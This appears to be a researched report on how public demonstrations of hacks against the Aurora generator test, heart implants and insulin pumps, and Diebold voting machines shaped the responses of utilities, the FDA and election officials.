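Zeller works for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes protective relays. He accepts the physics but thinks the demonstration left out obvious protection. The diesel engine had no overspeed limit and no switch to stop it when it vibrated too much. The relay did have a synchronism check, which blocks the breaker from closing when the two sides are out of step and can detect the problem within three cycles. The test team disabled it as part of the simulated attack. Zeller adds that the demonstration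 treated the security barriers as trivial. A real attacker would need to know the local grid, get into a communications link and get past at least one password, and the relay would have alerted the utility's operators.

Zeller reports that the team that ran the test maintained that all the protection was in place. Weiss says that the test did not compromise the relays and used their existing settings, which seems to contradict Zeller's account that the check was disabled. They could both be right if the team switched the check off through the relay's normal controls, but neither man says so.

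The disabled check is probably the weaker of Zeller's two complaints about protection. He warns in his own paper that an attacker with direct access to a relay can change or remove its protective functions, so a test of such an attack may reasonably start with the check disabled. His objection to the missing vibration and overspeed devices is stronger, because they can be separate from the relay and might have stopped the engine after the first jolt or two.

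The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, objected to the choice of machine. In written answers printed by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2009), it agreed with a colleague's remark that the test was "not a realistic representation" of how the power system would operate. NERC said the generator was rated at 3.5 megawatts, whereas the machines that supply most of the grid's power produce 300 to 1,100 megawatts and have more sophisticated protection. It said this protection would most likely isolate them long before they suffered such damage. It also said the laboratory had arranged the electrical connections in the attacker's favour. However, officials had told James Langevin, who chaired the subcommittee on cybersecurity, that the same method could work on larger generators. NERC thought a more comprehensive test would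 be very difficult, if not impossible, so both claims about large machines rest on engineering judgement.

In 2016 the security company Mission Secure bought a modern relay made by Zeller's employer and showed at a conference that it could lock out the operators and stop the relay from tripping. Weiss, who reports this in Control Global, says that the attackers were unfamiliar with relays and needed only a short time, though a substation manager who knew the equipment well helped develop the scenarios. This weakens the argument that passwords make relays hard to take over. But the company had physical access to the relay, so the demonstration is little evidence of how easily an outsider could reach one through a utility's network.

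### The advisory, the nuclear plants and the broadcast

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) marked the details "For Official Use Only" rather than classifying them, so that private companies could work on a remedy. On 21 June 2007, an information-sharing centre run by NERC sent an advisory to the 3,000 utilities. It recommended that they immediately strengthen access controls, add a delay before a breaker could close, and disable remote changes to relay settings, remote closing and automatic reclosing. NERC had no power to require any of these measures.

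Nuclear plants received their own version a day earlier, along with a letter in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for progress reports after 60 and 180 days. Tim Roxey, who led the private sector's work on Aurora, told Congress that the nuclear industry had completed 100% of the work by 20 September. His written statement refers to the 60-day measures, so the figure may exclude longer-term work not due until December.

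Roxey presented this as a success for voluntary cooperation without new regulation, but he also said that the nuclear industry had a strong regulator that was waiting for answers. The rest of the power industry had seen the same test and received similar advice, but it had no regulator's deadline and did much less. The regulator may not explain all of this difference, because the nuclear industry also had only 65 sites and a single well-organised association, which would have made any campaign easier to finish.

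CNN broadcast the video in late September, about a week after the nuclear plants' completion date. According to one account, DHS released the video to CNN, but CNN's own headline credited unnamed "sources". Some accounts also describe the video as previously classified, which does not match the marking DHS had chosen.

Joseph McClelland, head of reliability at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), told Congress in writing that the CNN broadcast had prompted the commission to re-examine its authority over urgent cyber risks. FERC could approve or reject NERC's standards but could not write its own. Al Green, a congressman from Texas, said "thank God for CNN" at the same hearing.

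### How many utilities acted?

At that hearing, on 17 October 2007, Langevin asked DHS what share of electric utilities had followed the advisory. Greg Garcia, the department's cybersecurity chief, had no figure because DHS did not collect the information or require anyone to provide it. Congress heard several other answers over the next year. The table's first three rows come from the 2007 hearing record. The fourth comes from the FERC chairman's testimony in *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resiliency and Security* (Kelliher, 2008), and the last from the House energy committee chairman's *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell* (Dingell, 2008).

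| Date | Source of the figure | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Roxey, for the nuclear industry | Work at nuclear plants | 100% complete |
| October 2007 | NERC's testimony | Share of the transmission grid that had acted or begun to act | About 75% |
| Late 2007 | NERC's written survey, 133 replies | Recommended measures | 60% complete, 34% in progress |
| May 2008 | FERC, more than 20 interviews | Response of each utility | None ignored the advisory, but compliance varied widely |
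| September 2008 | Dingell, on FERC's review of 30 utilities | Utilities with adequate protection | Two or three |

When Langevin asked about a survey that NERC was said to have sent out in August, David Whiteley, NERC's executive vice president, answered with the 75% figure and called it "hard data". In December he wrote to correct the record, because NERC had sent the written survey on 19 October, two days after he testified. NERC may have gathered information in some other way before the hearing, but he gave no other basis for the figure in his letter.

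Dark Reading's *Regulatory Holes Could Leave US Power Grid Open to Attack* reports that when NERC returned to the subcommittee in May 2008 without supporting data, Representative Bill Pascrell asked whether it thought the members were "a bunch of jerks" and called for NERC to be held in contempt. The article says the original claim was that 75% of vulnerabilities had been addressed. Whiteley had claimed less than that, since he included companies that had only started work.

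The written survey was only slightly better evidence. The 133 replies amount to about 4% of the number of utilities that received the advisory, although some came from very large companies that would account for a bigger share of the grid. Utilities assessed themselves, and could mark a measure only as complete, in progress or not being performed. Kelliher told Congress that the survey was not enough for FERC to be certain the utilities had dealt with the threat. It did not show which facilities the plans covered, what steps the utilities were taking or when they would finish.

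FERC therefore prepared to require utilities to answer more detailed questions. Industry associations objected that the answers might not stay confidential, so FERC's staff turned to voluntary interviews in February 2008 to avoid further delay. The interviews typically lasted six to eight hours, and the utilities brought documents to explain what they had done. By May, the staff had found progress at every company, but much work remained.

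Dingell calls FERC's work an "audit" of 30 utilities, but This Week in Security (2008), a blog that covered the September hearing, describes interviews with them, so the figure of two or three seems to rest largely on the utilities' own accounts. The utilities had every reason to make their work look good, which makes the poor result more believable. But Dingell was arguing for emergency powers over the grid, and his claim that the "vast majority" had not complied is harsher than Kelliher's testimony in May. Later interviews may have gone worse, or Dingell may have counted partial compliance as none.

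The low figure can be reconciled with NERC's survey, because the industry could complete most of the recommended measures while few utilities completed all of them. The advisory listed five immediate measures. If a utility had a 60% chance of completing each one, and the chances were independent, only about 8% of utilities would have completed all five, or two or three in 30. The close match is partly luck, since a utility that completes one measure is more likely to complete the others, and FERC may have used a different standard. The shortfall is serious because an Aurora attacker needs only one unprotected breaker in the right place.

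Confusion probably caused some of the inaction. Every utility that FERC interviewed by May had asked for more information about how the attack worked and how to prevent it. Roxey had complained in October that companies were hearing mixed messages, including that the flaw was too hard to exploit to matter. Weiss praised CNN for leaving out the technical details, which was sensible for a public broadcast, but utility engineers still needed to know which relays to change.

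### The 2010 alert and the quarrel over hardware

In October 2010, more than three years after its first advisory on Aurora, NERC issued a new recommendation, which suggests that the first had not worked. According to Zeller, NERC's recommendations included considering a hardware mitigation device, but did not require one. The device is an extra relay that detects when a machine suddenly drifts out of step and disconnects it. NERC endorsed no particular solution and left the choice to each utility's engineering judgement.

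Zeller argued that most utilities could do without the extra relay. They could instead extend the synchronism check to every breaker that might separate a generator from the grid, including those with manual switches, and add a delay before closing. He worried mainly about false alarms, because a badly set relay can shut down a large generator when nothing is wrong. NERC itself warned in its guidance that the relays could cause extended outages.

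The consultancy Quanta Technology tested several of the devices on a real-time grid simulator in 2011 and found that none was reliable in every situation. Weiss replied that the devices were meant for very fast faults that nothing else catches, but the tests had included slow faults and unusual frequencies, which other protection already covers. He also said that several utilities had used Quanta's report as a reason not to install any device. That would have been reasonable if they had made Zeller's changes instead, but Weiss did not say whether they had.

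Some parties to this argument had a commercial interest in it. Zeller's employer sold the relays that he considered adequate, and the contractor that ran the Idaho laboratory had applied for a patent on a method of preventing the attack. DHS told Congress in 2007 that several manufacturers wanted to license the method, though the subcommittee had heard that only one was selling a hardware fix. From 2012 to 2013, the Department of Defense arranged for utilities to install and monitor the devices, and two took part.

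At about the same time, Edward Markey and Henry Waxman, two members of Congress, surveyed utilities on whether they fully understood the Aurora problem, had assigned a team to it and had finished their repairs. Weiss cites the replies as evidence that the industry's interest was still low, but gives no numbers.

### The case that the gap remains

In his 2025 article for Control Global, Weiss argues that Aurora is still an existential threat. Most cybersecurity work focuses on networks, but an Aurora attack involves no malicious software that network monitoring could detect. He adds that a company cannot detect tampering from an inventory of its control equipment, which a recent federal guide recommends. Repairing or replacing large machines could take 9 to 18 months or longer.

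Weiss gives three examples of real Aurora events. In one, a utility's relays damaged cooling motors at an American data centre by reconnecting them out of step. This shows that the physical effect occurs in ordinary use, but nobody knows whether it was deliberate. In another, a turbine at an Iranian power plant was destroyed when its coupling failed in a similar way to the one in Idaho, but the similarity does not establish the cause. The strongest example is the Russian cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in December 2016, which, according to Weiss, tried to damage equipment by reclosing breakers, as the Idaho test had done.

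Zeller had already made much of the industry's case against this in his 2011 paper, where he says that existing relays can prevent the attack if utilities set them properly and secure them well. He and Weiss disagree less about engineering than this suggests, because Zeller also concludes that an unprotected system is vulnerable and that each utility has to check its own connections. It is unclear how many have done so. Weiss relies on anecdotes and the survey by Markey and Waxman, while Zeller's paper explains what relays can do but does not show how utilities have set them.

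### How much did the test force?

The government began working on a remedy before the test wrecked the generator on 4 March 2007. The Idaho researchers had briefed Langevin and DHS in January, and DHS had approached the nuclear industry in February. The test may well have helped to keep that work moving. DHS, the laboratory and industry engineers agreed on the protective measures by mid-June, which is fast for a problem that involved thousands of companies.

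The broadcast deserves even less credit for the early work, since the advisory was already three months old when it aired. It deserves more credit for what followed, since Langevin cited CNN's report when he opened the October hearing, and FERC began trying to collect details from utilities within a week of that hearing. Kelliher later asked Congress for stronger powers, citing the uneven response to Aurora.

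FERC approved mandatory cybersecurity standards in January 2008, but NERC had submitted them in August 2006, before the generator test, so they were not a response to it. The standards let each utility decide which of its assets were critical. Weiss told the October hearing that many of the largest utilities had decided that none of their power stations qualified. NERC confirmed that the standards did not include the steps needed to protect against Aurora, and argued that the public process for writing standards was unsuitable for such a sensitive flaw.

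The test probably achieved the laboratory's aim of making decision-makers take physical damage from a cyberattack seriously, but it had much less effect on the power industry's equipment. The best evidence from the first 15 months after the advisory indicates that most utilities outside the nuclear industry took some action, but few did enough.

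## Medical device hacking and the FDA's response since 2008

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale and monitors them afterwards, so it had more direct power over device makers than anyone had over most utilities in the Aurora case. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on heart implants and drug pumps since 2008, and the FDA's response has changed a great deal. The 2008 attack on a heart defibrillator led to no recall. In 2015 the FDA told hospitals to stop using a drug pump because of its security flaws, and in 2017 about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States needed new software. Since 2023, makers of connected devices have had to provide evidence of their devices' security before selling them. But after a man with diabetes showed in 2011 that a stranger could command his insulin pump, the manufacturer took until 2019 to recall that family of pumps.

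### The 2008 defibrillator study

An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin near the collarbone and shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust it by radio, using a computer called a programmer. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues tested whether someone without a programmer could also adjust one by radio. They used a Medtronic Maximo, a model introduced in 2003. The team included a practising cardiologist.

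The researchers recorded the radio traffic between the programmer and the implant with laboratory equipment and a software radio, a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer. The implant sent the patient's name, medical history and heart signals unencrypted. The researchers then turned the programmer off and replayed its recorded commands, and the implant carried them out. They changed the patient's name, switched off all the treatments, and triggered the small shock that surgeons use to provoke a dangerous rhythm when they test a new implant. The programmer's software makes it hard for a doctor to give that shock by accident while the treatments are off. The implant itself had no such check, so an attacker who bypassed the programmer could trigger the shock with the treatments off.

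The attack worked from only a few centimetres away, and the researchers did not try to extend the range. It was also unreliable. They replayed the command to switch off treatment 24 times before confirming that it had worked, and at least 3 of 30 attempts to trigger a shock succeeded. They used a resistor in place of a heart. Halperin and colleagues report that the attack worked without the official programmer or a magnet to wake the implant. Later accounts made it sound harder by saying that it used the programmer or needed the magnet.

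The researchers left out details that an attacker could copy, and they proposed defences. One was a chip that chirps to warn the patient and draws its power from the incoming radio signal, so it doesn't drain the implant's battery. They tested it between a layer of bacon and a bed of minced beef, and could hear it from a metre away.

### Insulin pumps on stage

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2011, Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, described how he had made his own insulin pump respond to a stranger's remote control. An attacker would have to be within a couple of hundred feet, according to the Associated Press report *Insulin pumps, monitors vulnerable to hacking* (Robertson, 2011). Radcliffe could also make two blood-sugar monitors repeat old readings, which might lead a patient to take the wrong dose.

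Radcliffe kept the pump maker's name secret at first and said he would contact the manufacturers after his talk. Three weeks later he named Medtronic. Robertson (2011) reported in *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk* that the Department of Homeland Security had helped introduce Radcliffe to the company, but he said it ignored his calls and emails. Medtronic would not discuss its dealings with him and called the risk of deliberate tampering "extremely low". Three weeks is a short time to judge a company's response, and in his public statements Radcliffe deliberately left out technical details that Medtronic would need for a repair.

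Medtronic and Radcliffe also disagreed about whether patients could protect themselves. Medtronic had said that patients could turn off the pump's wireless function. Radcliffe replied that the function he had used could not be turned off, so the pump needed a deeper fix. The following month, Pharmacy Times' *Insulin Pump Hacking Unlikely, Says Medtronic* (2011) reported that the company was promising added protection in its next generation of pumps, which would not help people already wearing the older ones.

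In October 2011 Barnaby Jack, then a researcher at the security company McAfee, took over an insulin pump from up to 300 feet away at a conference in Miami, according to The Washington Times (2011). He said he had given the maker the details. A few months later he repeated the attack in San Francisco on a pump strapped to a mannequin and ordered what would have been a lethal dose. The American College of Cardiology's *Hack Attacks* (2012) identifies the pump as another Medtronic product.

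Jack then turned to heart implants. In a video he showed at a Melbourne conference in 2012, he used a laptop to make one deliver 830-volt shocks. iTnews' *Hacked terminals capable of causing pacemaker deaths* gives the range as about 30 feet and calls the implant a pacemaker. It was presumably a defibrillator, since Jack explains in IOActive's *Broken Hearts* (2013) that pacemakers cannot deliver high-voltage shocks. By then, manufacturers had given many implants longer-range radios, partly so that doctors could monitor patients at home. These radios removed the most reassuring limit of the 2008 attack, its short range.

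Jack spoke of "mass murder" in Melbourne, but in an article four months later he called the threat to any one patient "slim". He died in July 2013, shortly before he was due to present more of this work.

### What the demonstrations changed at the FDA

In response to Radcliffe's findings, Representatives Anna Eshoo and Edward Markey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to look at how the government handled wireless medical devices. GAO's report, *Medical Devices* (2012), is the best evidence of how the early demonstrations affected the FDA.

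GAO examined the FDA's reviews of a defibrillator system in 2001 and an insulin pump in 2006, both of which researchers later hacked. It looked at eight areas of security, such as access control and the repair of known flaws. The FDA had considered accidental threats, such as radio interference, in four of these areas, but had not considered deliberate attacks in any. In its 2012 review of another defibrillator, the FDA was more thorough about accidents but still did not consider attackers. GAO did not generalise from this small sample of three devices.

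FDA officials said they judged a device by its intended use and that the agency could not control misuse, noting that a scalpel can also be a weapon. They had not thought deliberate attacks realistic during the earlier reviews, but told GAO that the researchers' demonstrations supported the possibility and that future reviews would consider such attacks. Officials from one manufacturer said they had also begun to plan for malicious attacks. These are rare first-hand statements that demonstrations changed people's minds, although both groups were answering an auditor and had reason to sound responsive.

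The FDA could easily have missed the 2008 study if it had relied on manufacturers' reports. Makers of the highest-risk devices must send the agency annual reports that mention relevant scientific literature. The reports on the defibrillator discussed published work on electromagnetic interference but left out the 2008 attack, and those on the insulin pump left out a 2010 attack by another academic team.

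In June 2013 the FDA published a safety communication and draft guidance on the security information that makers should include when they apply to sell a device. Two researchers, Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, had just reported passwords built permanently into roughly 300 devices from about 40 companies, according to *Medical Devices Hard-Coded Passwords* (2013) by ICS-CERT, the Homeland Security team that handled flaws in industrial and medical equipment. According to The Washington Post's *FDA, facing cybersecurity threats, tightens medical-device standards* (2013), their findings contributed to the FDA's decision.

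There were other causes. GAO had recommended a plan ten months earlier, and Morgan Lewis (2013), a law firm, also cites a rise in reports of viruses on devices and hospital networks. Baker Donelson, another law firm, traces the FDA's concerns to a November 2009 communication. A list of passwords is much less dramatic than a poisoned mannequin, but it may have been more useful to a regulator than a stage demonstration because it showed a habit across the industry rather than a fault in one product.

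### Hospira's drug pumps

Infusion pumps deliver medicines into a patient's vein at a set rate. Rios found flaws in several made by Hospira, a large American supplier. ICS-CERT began discussing his findings on the LifeCare pump with the company in May 2014 but did not publish *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities* (2015) until a year later, after the flaws had become public. By then Hospira had written a safer version of the software, but hospitals could not install it because the FDA was still reviewing it.

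The FDA issued its own LifeCare alert on 13 May 2015. FDA's *Cybersecurity*, the agency's running list of alerts, says that the FDA and Hospira became aware of the flaws after a researcher "released information" about them. If this refers to the public release, it conflicts with ICS-CERT's account of a year of private discussion with the company. NBC Bay Area reports that the FDA acted after receiving a video from Rios. In the video, he remotely took control of a different Hospira pump, the Symbiq, and changed the amount of medicine it delivered.

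ICS-CERT circulated a private notice about the Symbiq pump on 23 June 2015 and made it public in July. On 31 July, the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using the pump. According to the Associated Press, as cited by NBC Bay Area, this was the first time the agency had given such advice because of a security flaw. It was only advice, and the American Hospital Association (2015) told its members to move to other pumps "as soon as possible" without setting a deadline.

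The Symbiq got a stronger warning than the LifeCare partly because an attacker could operate it remotely, as Rios had shown. Hospira said nobody could operate a LifeCare pump remotely because a nurse had to enter each dose at the bedside, though an intruder could alter the stored drug limits that the pump uses to catch mistakes.

The Symbiq was also an unusually easy product to warn against. According to MD+DI's *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses* (2015), Hospira announced in May 2013 that it would retire the pump for business reasons. It did so two months before the FDA's warning. The warning therefore did not cause the withdrawal, and Hospira lost few future sales because of it, though it may have led hospitals to stop using the pump sooner. For the pumps still in use, Hospira offered changes to the settings that blocked the remote route of attack.

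### The short seller and the St. Jude implants

On 25 August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that attackers could disable heart implants made by St. Jude Medical or drain their batteries. Muddy Waters was a short seller and had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall. Its information came from MedSec, a security company that would share in the profits and had not told St. Jude about the flaws first. Muddy Waters withheld technical details, so patients and doctors could not check the claims. Investors reacted the same day, and St. Jude's shares fell by about 5%.

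St. Jude called the claims false. A few days later, University of Michigan researchers led by Kevin Fu, a co-author of the 2008 defibrillator study, challenged one piece of the evidence. The report had presented a screen of error messages as proof that an attack had crashed an implant. The Michigan team got the same messages from a working implant that was not connected to a heart. They said only that this evidence did not show the implants were insecure. News reports that treated the rebuttal as a refutation of all the claims overstated it.

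St. Jude sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation in September. To defend itself, Muddy Waters had the security firm Bishop Fox test the devices, and in October it filed the results in court. Bishop Fox confirmed that an attacker could interfere with the implant through St. Jude's home monitor, a bedside box that reads the implant and sends data to the doctor. Bishop Fox was working for the defendants, so its report carried less weight than a neutral test would have.

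On 9 January 2017, the FDA confirmed that the system had vulnerabilities, and St. Jude released an update for the home monitors. The update installed automatically on any monitor that was plugged in and connected. Patients would have missed it if they were still following the advice of a cardiologist on MedSec's board, who had recommended in the short seller's report that they unplug their monitors.

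Muddy Waters complained that the update did not deal with a universal code that could control the implants themselves. A fix for pacemakers came on 29 August 2017, a year after the report, and made the pacemaker check that any device sending it commands was authorized. Legally this was a recall, but patients kept their pacemakers and visited a clinic for a software update that took about three minutes. A similar update for defibrillators followed in April 2018.

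In a warning letter of April 2017, the FDA said that St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment in 2014 and had not properly used its findings in its own risk assessments. The company had therefore known about part of the problem without fixing it, which strengthens the case that publicity led to the repair. But Abbott completed its purchase of St. Jude five days before the first update, and a new owner has its own reasons to clear up an old dispute. The pacemaker update probably resulted from the actions of both the short seller Muddy Waters, which made the issue public, and the FDA, which could investigate the company's files.

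It is harder to say whether MedSec should have gone to an investor. MedSec argued that St. Jude had a poor record on security and would have ignored a private report, and the 2014 assessment partly supports this. But the arrangement gave MedSec an incentive to cause alarm, because it stood to earn more the further St. Jude's shares fell, whether or not patients became safer. The FDA's list of alerts describes MedSec only as "an independent research firm".

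### The pumps that nobody could update

On 27 June 2019 Medtronic recalled its MiniMed 508 and Paradigm insulin pumps. A nearby attacker could connect to the pumps by radio and change their settings, and the company could not update them. ACP's *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019) reports that about 4,000 American patients were affected. The FDA advised patients to switch to newer models.

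These were old designs of the kind that Radcliffe and Jack had attacked in 2011. The federal advisory credited both of them, along with Rios and his colleague Jonathan Butts, who had taken up the problem again. According to Wired, Rios and Butts grew frustrated that their warnings had not led to a recall, so they built a phone app that could control the pumps from nearby. They showed it to FDA officials in mid-June 2019, and Medtronic announced the recall before the end of the month.

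The timing suggests that the app brought the recall forward, though Medtronic may already have been preparing it. The app gave the officials little new technical information, since the basic attack was eight years old. But it showed that an attack that had once needed an expert with a large antenna could now be carried out by pressing a button on a phone.

The table compares the main actions. The starting dates are not equivalent, because some are private notices and others are public demonstrations.

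| Device | Who saw the evidence first | FDA or company action | Time taken | Could software fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospira Symbiq pump | Government and maker, by 23 June 2015 | Advice to stop using it, 31 July 2015 | About 5 weeks | Partly, by changing settings |
| St. Jude home monitor | Investors, 25 August 2016 | Automatic update, 9 January 2017 | 4½ months | Yes |
| St. Jude pacemakers | Investors, 25 August 2016 | Recall for an update, 29 August 2017 | 12 months | Yes, at a clinic |
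| Medtronic insulin pumps | Conference audience, August 2011 | Recall for replacement, 27 June 2019 | Almost 8 years | No |

The Symbiq's five weeks would be more than 14 months if counted from Rios's first report on Hospira's pumps. Even by that count, the insulin pumps took far longer than any other case, although a wrong dose of insulin can kill and Jack had demonstrated the danger on stage. Medtronic could help these patients only by replacing their pumps. By 2019 relatively few people still wore the old pumps, so a recall was much cheaper than it would have been in 2011.

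Medtronic only partly kept its promise of better protection in later pumps. In September 2022 the FDA warned of a flaw in the newer MiniMed 600 series that could also lead to a wrong dose. An attacker had to be nearby while the patient was pairing the pump with another device, which left much less opportunity for an attack than before.

### When the cure carries a risk

Updating a pacemaker's software can make the device malfunction. In its notice on the 2017 pacemaker update, the FDA gave failure rates from the manufacturer's earlier updates. In 0.161% of cases the update was incomplete and the device went back to its old software, in 0.023% it lost its settings, and in 0.003% it stopped working completely. At those rates, if all 465,000 patients had accepted the update, about 750 pacemakers would have gone back to the old software, 107 would have lost their settings, and 14 would have stopped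 working.

No patient was known to have been hacked, so the update made sense only if future attacks were likely enough to outweigh even fourteen failures, and nobody could estimate that likelihood well. The FDA left the choice to patients and their doctors. For people who depend on the pacemaker for every heartbeat, it suggested doing the update where staff could provide temporary pacing. It advised against precautionary surgery to replace the devices.

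Security measures can also endanger patients. Fu told the American College of Cardiology to imagine an unconscious patient whose malfunctioning implant needs a password. Experts told GAO that encryption could shorten an implant's battery life, so the patient would need the next operation sooner, though two researchers thought newer technology had largely solved this. The FDA also told GAO that most software problems in medical devices came from revisions made after its review, which is a reason to take time testing security patches. According to ICS-CERT's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015), if Symbiq pumps were disconnected from the network, staff would have to update each pump's drug library by hand and might make mistakes.

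Some diabetics valued the flaw in the old Medtronic pumps. Because the pumps accepted outside commands, patients could connect them to homemade software that adjusted their insulin automatically, years before many such systems were on sale. For these patients, complying with the recall meant giving up a treatment that worked.

Alarm may also put people off treatment. A trade association's spokeswoman said in 2011 that diabetics faced a greater risk from not monitoring their blood sugar than from hackers. She had an interest in saying so, but Radcliffe agreed that patients should keep using their pumps. *Hackers can kill Diabetics with Insulin Pumps from a half mile away* (Hanselman, 2011), a pump wearer's response to the coverage, called it "fear mongering". The headline he objected to had also confused two attacks, since the half-mile range applied to the blood-sugar monitors, not the pump.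 The worry about treatment is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mostly opinion. Nobody in these disputes produced a count of patients who had refused an implant or abandoned a pump because of a demonstration.

### Has anyone been hurt?

In 2008, Halperin and colleagues knew of no patient harmed by a malicious attack on an implant, and in 2012 GAO found no documented attack outside a laboratory. As of September 2026, the FDA still stated on its list of alerts from 2013 to 2025 that it knew of no injuries or deaths from security incidents in the cases listed, and of no device in clinical use that anyone had deliberately targeted.

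GAO gave good reasons not to rely too heavily on the lack of known attacks. The FDA's reporting system depends on reports from hospitals and manufacturers. A doctor who sees chest pain and a racing heart may not consider whether someone has reprogrammed the implant. Even if the doctor reports the event, the FDA may be unable to tell an attack from a malfunction. The record is much stronger evidence that such attacks are rare or absent than that none has ever happened.

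In June 2024 criminals disabled the computer systems of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. The attack did not involve tampering with an implant or a pump, so it does not contradict the FDA's statement. Ordinary device faults have done more proven harm than hackers. In October 2016, during the argument over hacking, St. Jude recalled defibrillators whose batteries could run down early, a defect linked to two deaths.

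### Section 524B

For years the FDA's security guidance only made recommendations. In December 2016 the agency published advice for devices already on the market, and in 2018 it said it wanted the power to require manufacturers to build devices that could be updated. In 2022 senators and representatives from both parties introduced the PATCH Act, which contained much of what the agency wanted. Congress left the security provisions out of a funding bill that September, then included a version of them in a spending act that became law on 29 December 2022.

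Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. It must also show reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and be able to supply patches regularly, or as soon as possible for critical flaws. It must list the device's software components so that hospitals can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects their devices. The FDA can reject an application that lacks this evidence.

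The FDA counts devices with short-range radio or a USB port as able to connect to the internet. This matters because the pumps hacked in 2011 communicated by radio and were not on the internet. The agency's guidance on these duties dates from 27 June 2025, when it replaced a September 2023 version, and the FDA still listed it as current in September 2026.

Radcliffe's talk led to the GAO inquiry, and FDA officials told GAO that demonstrations had changed their view of attackers. The evidence that the talk led to the new law is weaker, because by 2022 criminals were regularly shutting down hospitals with ransomware, which gave Congress a separate reason to act. Still, the law's requirement that devices be patchable addresses the problem that Radcliffe raised in 2011 and that Medtronic could solve only by replacing its pumps.

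Section 524B applies to applications made after it took effect, so it did not require manufacturers to rebuild devices already in use, which hospitals can keep for a decade or more. In January 2025, almost two years after the law took effect, the FDA warned about flaws in Contec patient monitors already in hospitals and homes.

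## Voting machine hacks and the officials who kept or withdrew the machines

Each US state approves its own voting machines, and some leave part of the choice to counties, so officials shown much the same evidence have reached different decisions. In 2007 California withdrew most of its Diebold touchscreens after computer scientists showed they could infect the machines with vote-stealing software. Georgia used Diebold touchscreens statewide until the end of 2019. It then bought another touchscreen system, which researchers also hacked. In late 2026 Georgia was still using that system without the maker's security update.

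### The memory card in Leon County

Ion Sancho, the elections supervisor of Leon County, Florida, let critics of electronic voting attack his equipment. *Black Box Voting Attempts to Penetrate The Leon County Florida Optical Scan* (Sancho, 2005) describes three attempts over four months by two computer experts, Herbert Thompson and Harri Hursti. The county used Diebold optical scanners, which read hand-marked paper ballots. Each scanner stored its count on a removable memory card, which also held a small program that printed the results.

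The best-known test took place on 13 December 2005. Hursti altered one memory card in his hotel room that morning, then sat outside the office while Sancho drew a scanner at random and ran a mock election. Eight people voted on whether someone could hack the system with a memory card. Two voted yes and six voted no, but the scanner reported seven yes and one no.

Pynchon (2006), a Florida campaigner who witnessed the hack, explains in *The Hursti Hack and Its Importance to Our Nation* that Hursti had added votes to one answer and subtracted votes from the other before voting began. The result fits starting counts of five for "yes" and minus five for "no", which cancel out, so the total still matched the eight ballots. Hursti had also changed the printing program so that the scanner's pre-vote report showed zeros. The county's central computer accepted the false result without a warning.

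Sancho told the people in the room that Leon County had agreed an hour earlier to replace its Diebold system, so this test did not cause the decision. *Sancho to scrap voting machines* (Burlew, 2005) reports that the county was also in a dispute with Diebold, which wanted it to use equipment that would leave no paper trail. The earlier tests may have influenced the decision, but the dispute gave the county another reason to drop Diebold.

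The test had clearer effects elsewhere. According to an activist account, Scoop's *ES Reneges On Leon County Deal 2 Days Before HAVA Deadline*, two other counties dropped Diebold, Pennsylvania decertified its scanners and California sent its machines back for federal testing. California also asked its own experts to read the source code. *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop, 2006) confirmed that Hursti's attack worked and needed no passwords. The experts found 16 more programming errors, some of which could give an attacker complete control of a scanner. But they judged the problems manageable, because Diebold could fix each error with a few lines of code and a recount of the paper ballots would expose an attack.

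Sancho then had trouble buying other machines. The manufacturer ES&S had agreed to supply the county but pulled out two days before a federal deadline for new equipment, according to Scoop.

### One minute with a touchscreen

Leon County could recount its paper ballots, but the AccuVote-TS, a Diebold touchscreen, recorded votes only electronically. *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine* (Feldman, Halderman and Felten, September 2006) showed that a person with one minute alone with the machine could install software that moved votes between candidates and altered every log to match. One of the Princeton researchers could pick the machine's lock in under 10 seconds, and a common key used for office furniture and hotel minibars also opened it.

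The researchers' demonstration program spread between machines on the memory cards that election staff use, so an attacker could start with access to just one machine or card. More than 33,000 of the machines were in service, including all of those in Maryland and Georgia. The researchers concluded that better software could fix some of the flaws but that others required new hardware.

Diebold's president called the study "unrealistic and inaccurate". According to *Flaws demonstrated in electronic voting machines*, a local newspaper report, he said that the team had tested out-of-date software and ignored the physical security around real machines, and that those machines are never networked. *Refuting Diebold's Response*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, replied that the researchers had used the newest version they could get, which had run in national elections.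 The attack did not need a network, because the program spread by memory card. As for physical security, some counties sent machines home with poll workers the night before an election.

### Six decisions

In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state, had University of California scientists attack and inspect three manufacturers' voting systems. electionline (2007) put the expected cost at $1.8 million, most of which the manufacturers would pay. Wagner and Bishop, who had called Diebold's problems manageable the year before, led the work. The California Secretary of State lists Feldman and Halderman among the reviewers. The reviewers found serious flaws in every system they tested.

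Bowen withdrew approval from all three manufacturers' systems and reapproved them the same night with conditions, so "decertified" overstates what happened to some of them. According to GovTech's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*, counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens only for early voting and to provide one machine per polling place for disabled voters, and they had to hand-count every vote cast on them. Bowen reapproved touchscreens from Hart, the third manufacturer, and all the optical scanners with extra security and auditing rules.

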